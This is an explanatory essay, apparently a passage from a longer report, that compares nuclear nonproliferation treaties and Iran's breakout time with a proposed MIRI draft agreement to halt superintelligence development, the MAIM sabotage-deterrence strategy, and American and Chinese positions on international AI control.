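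By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants, starting the day after the Board's finding of June 2025. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations, the two countries began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader. The US government's reasons included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon, but also changing the regime. A ceasefire reached in April collapsed in July, and the conflict was still going on in early December. The US Defense Department put its military cost at $48.3 billion by November.

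The 2025 strikes heavily damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended inspectors' access to its most highly enriched uranium. An attack can destroy a known facility while making the remaining material harder to find.

The attacks also split the treaty's members. They meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, withdrew the draft and called a third failure "disastrous". The 2015 conference failed because the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle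 East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed because Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

### Why states accept inspectors

Most states that accept IAEA inspections have never wanted a bomb, or have decided that they are safer if their neighbours don't have one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers them something in return, since Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors to almost 60 countries.

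Military alliances also reduce the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and most European members of NATO rely on the American arsenal to deter an attack. Weaker promises offer less protection. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

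The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal by design. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and they have not carried out the disarmament that many other members believe they promised. India and Pakistan refused to join a treaty they considered discriminatory, and both built bombs. Even so, nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected. When governments were negotiating the treaty, the expectation was 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years, and there are nine today. The treaty is not the only reason, since alliances, cost and American pressure also held states back.

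Rewarding a country with civil nuclear technology can bring it closer to a bomb, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material. AI chips pose the same problem, since they can run permitted models or train forbidden ones.

### What an AI agreement could offer

The main reward for membership in the MIRI draft is continued use of AI. Members could keep running existing models, own large clusters under supervision and train specialised systems for uses such as medicine. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues also suggest security benefits for members and economic sanctions against holdouts.

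This offer would be a strong incentive for most countries, because they cannot make advanced chips themselves and a US–Chinese coalition would control nearly all the supply. It would be a much weaker incentive for the United States and China, which already have both chips and models. Each would instead gain assurance that the other was not building superintelligence, along with protection from the dangers of building it itself.

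The value of that assurance depends on what a government thinks superintelligence would do. If it expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, a verified ban is worth almost any sacrifice and cheating makes no sense. If it expects the winner to gain lasting military dominance, it has an enormous incentive to cheat, and access to today's models is poor compensation for complying. A nuclear bomb is much closer to the second case, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly because one more bomb would not let most countries dominate anyone.

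The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in that its limits on training apply equally to every country. Control over the agreement is much less equal, because the executive council could amend it by consensus while other members could only recommend changes. This would prevent the kind of deadlock that has stopped three nuclear review conferences, but countries outside the council might resent that the two strongest members could rewrite the treaty.

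The United States and China could also both find the terms unfair. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. China could object that a freeze would leave American companies with the best existing models.

### Breakout time

Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted other governments to have time to react if Iran broke it. They aimed for a breakout time (the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb) of about a year. Calculating the breakout time from the deal's limits gives roughly the same figure.

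Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Starting from natural uranium, it takes about 5,360 SWU to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment. The deal let Iran keep a small stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, which already embodied about 950 SWU, and run 5,060 old centrifuges at its enrichment plant. If each centrifuge delivered 0.9 SWU a year, Iran would have needed

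(5,360 − 950) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years

By June 2025 Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent. Enriching enough of it to 90 percent for one bomb takes only about 62 separative work units, which 5,060 centrifuges could deliver in five days. The five days exclude the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges and build the weapon. A state can therefore finish much of the work before it openly breaks the rules.

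An AI developer with a large stock of chips and a capable model is in a similar position. The table compares the speed of several violations with that of official responses. The training times depend on how efficiently the chips work.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Iran's breakout under the 2015 deal | About 1 year |
| From the Board's 2006 decision on Iran to the first UN sanctions | 10 months |
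| Training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 12 to 29 days |
| Arrival of test-ban inspectors after a request | Up to 6 days |
| Explanation from an accused state in the MIRI draft | Up to 5 days |
| Access for inspectors in the MIRI draft, once approved | Up to 24 hours |
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI limit) on 100,000 H100s | About 3 hours |
| Copying one terabyte of model weights at one gigabit per second | A little over 2 hours |

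Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because AI can change quickly. Their draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if a government took all five days and admitted inspectors 24 hours later, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the meantime, or 52 times the draft's limit. The executive council would also need time to reach agreement. It could order an inspection without waiting for an explanation, but even in one day the same chips could perform almost nine times the limit.

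Exceeding the limit would not in itself be catastrophic, because the draft deliberately sets it low. But nobody knows how large the safety margin is, whereas the Iran negotiators could calculate how much enrichment a bomb required.

Governments could lengthen the AI breakout time by destroying chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, as long as algorithms did not improve. They reject this approach because it would also end the permitted uses of AI, and because they think monitoring can work. Governments could instead respond faster to violations. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

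Renewable licences would work like the snapback in the Iran deal, because the penalty would take effect unless governments agreed to prevent it. It could also take effect within hours. But each government would have to trust that a rival would not switch off the computers in its hospitals or armed forces during an unrelated crisis, and that hackers could not do so either. Separate licences for large training clusters would limit that damage. Licensing would not recover model weights already copied to chips outside the system.

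### Penalties in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, the response begins with questions to the accused state. If the executive council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members should try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before taking protective actions.

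Several rules are supposed to keep such attacks limited. The attacker must explain publicly which AI activity it is trying to stop and under what conditions it will end the attack. It must not seize territory or try to change the government, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action or treat it as aggression.

Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the permitted aims of force in a treaty makes deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. They point out that countries already attack programmes they fear, citing Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran. That is a fair argument for addressing force in a treaty, but the war of 2026 shows that a list of permitted aims may do little to restrain countries once fighting begins.

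The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part of the draft. It would require the United States to accept a Chinese missile strike on an American data centre as legitimate, or China to accept an American strike on a Chinese one. The executive council could hardly prevent such a crisis, because its two initial members would be the accuser and the accused. The threat of a strike is more credible against a small country, but most frontier AI development doesn't take place in small countries.

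The legal basis is also weak. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but training a model falls well short of one. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A Security Council resolution could authorise force, but the United States or China could veto any resolution aimed at itself.

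A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice and keep the facilities it built as a member. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face enforcement action after leaving. These terms would close a gap that North Korea exploited, but only if the departing state obeys them. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and suggest keeping key chips in third countries, which would confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

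### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on threats and does not require a treaty first. It predicts that a state will sabotage any rival that seems close to using AI to dominate the world, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

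The sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They hope the threat alone would persuade each side to hold back.

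MAIM's advantage is that it needs no vote and little trust, and no state can veto it. Even the possibility of sabotage might make a company or government hesitate to spend billions on a huge training run. MAIM also requires far less detection than a full ban, because it targets only projects large enough to threaten other great powers.

But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading on one important point. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can recognise. Under MAIM, a state has to attack beforehand, on its own estimate of what a rival's computers are about to achieve. Let p be the probability it gives to a decisive breakthrough, L the loss it would suffer from one, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If an attack would certainly work, the state gains from attacking when

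p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a state would lose a hundred times as much by ignoring a violation as by responding to it, a 1 percent suspicion is enough to act on, but if it would lose only twice as much, it should wait until it is more than 50 percent sure. American and Chinese leaders may disagree widely about how large the loss from a violation would be, so neither could easily predict what the other would tolerate. A treaty with a fixed limit on chips or training would help by giving both sides the same warning threshold.

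Sabotage also works less well if the developer can recover. A damaged training run can resume from a saved checkpoint, and a company can spread its work across several sites or keep copies of the weights elsewhere. These precautions would give the attacker a reason to strike earlier and harder. A state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide its data centres, which would make monitoring more difficult for everyone.

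### The American and Chinese positions

Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures while support grows. They may be right, but they are predicting how leaders would act on a view that neither government had adopted.

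Official statements from 2025 support this view. In July China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, focused on sharing the technology and setting common standards, not on stopping its development. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. But in the same week President Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so his administration did not oppose all international verification. The two countries' main agreement on AI risk, which Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

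Each country also has a reason to wait for the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei proposed that US law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next, which would use up a third to half of that lead. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

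Even a signed agreement might not last. A US treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the test-ban treaty failed 48 to 51 in 1999. President Obama avoided that vote on the Iran deal by not submitting it as a treaty, which also made it easy for his successor to leave. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an AI agreement could survive the next American election, and American negotiators would have to decide how far to trust promises from a government with no independent courts or free press to expose a breach.
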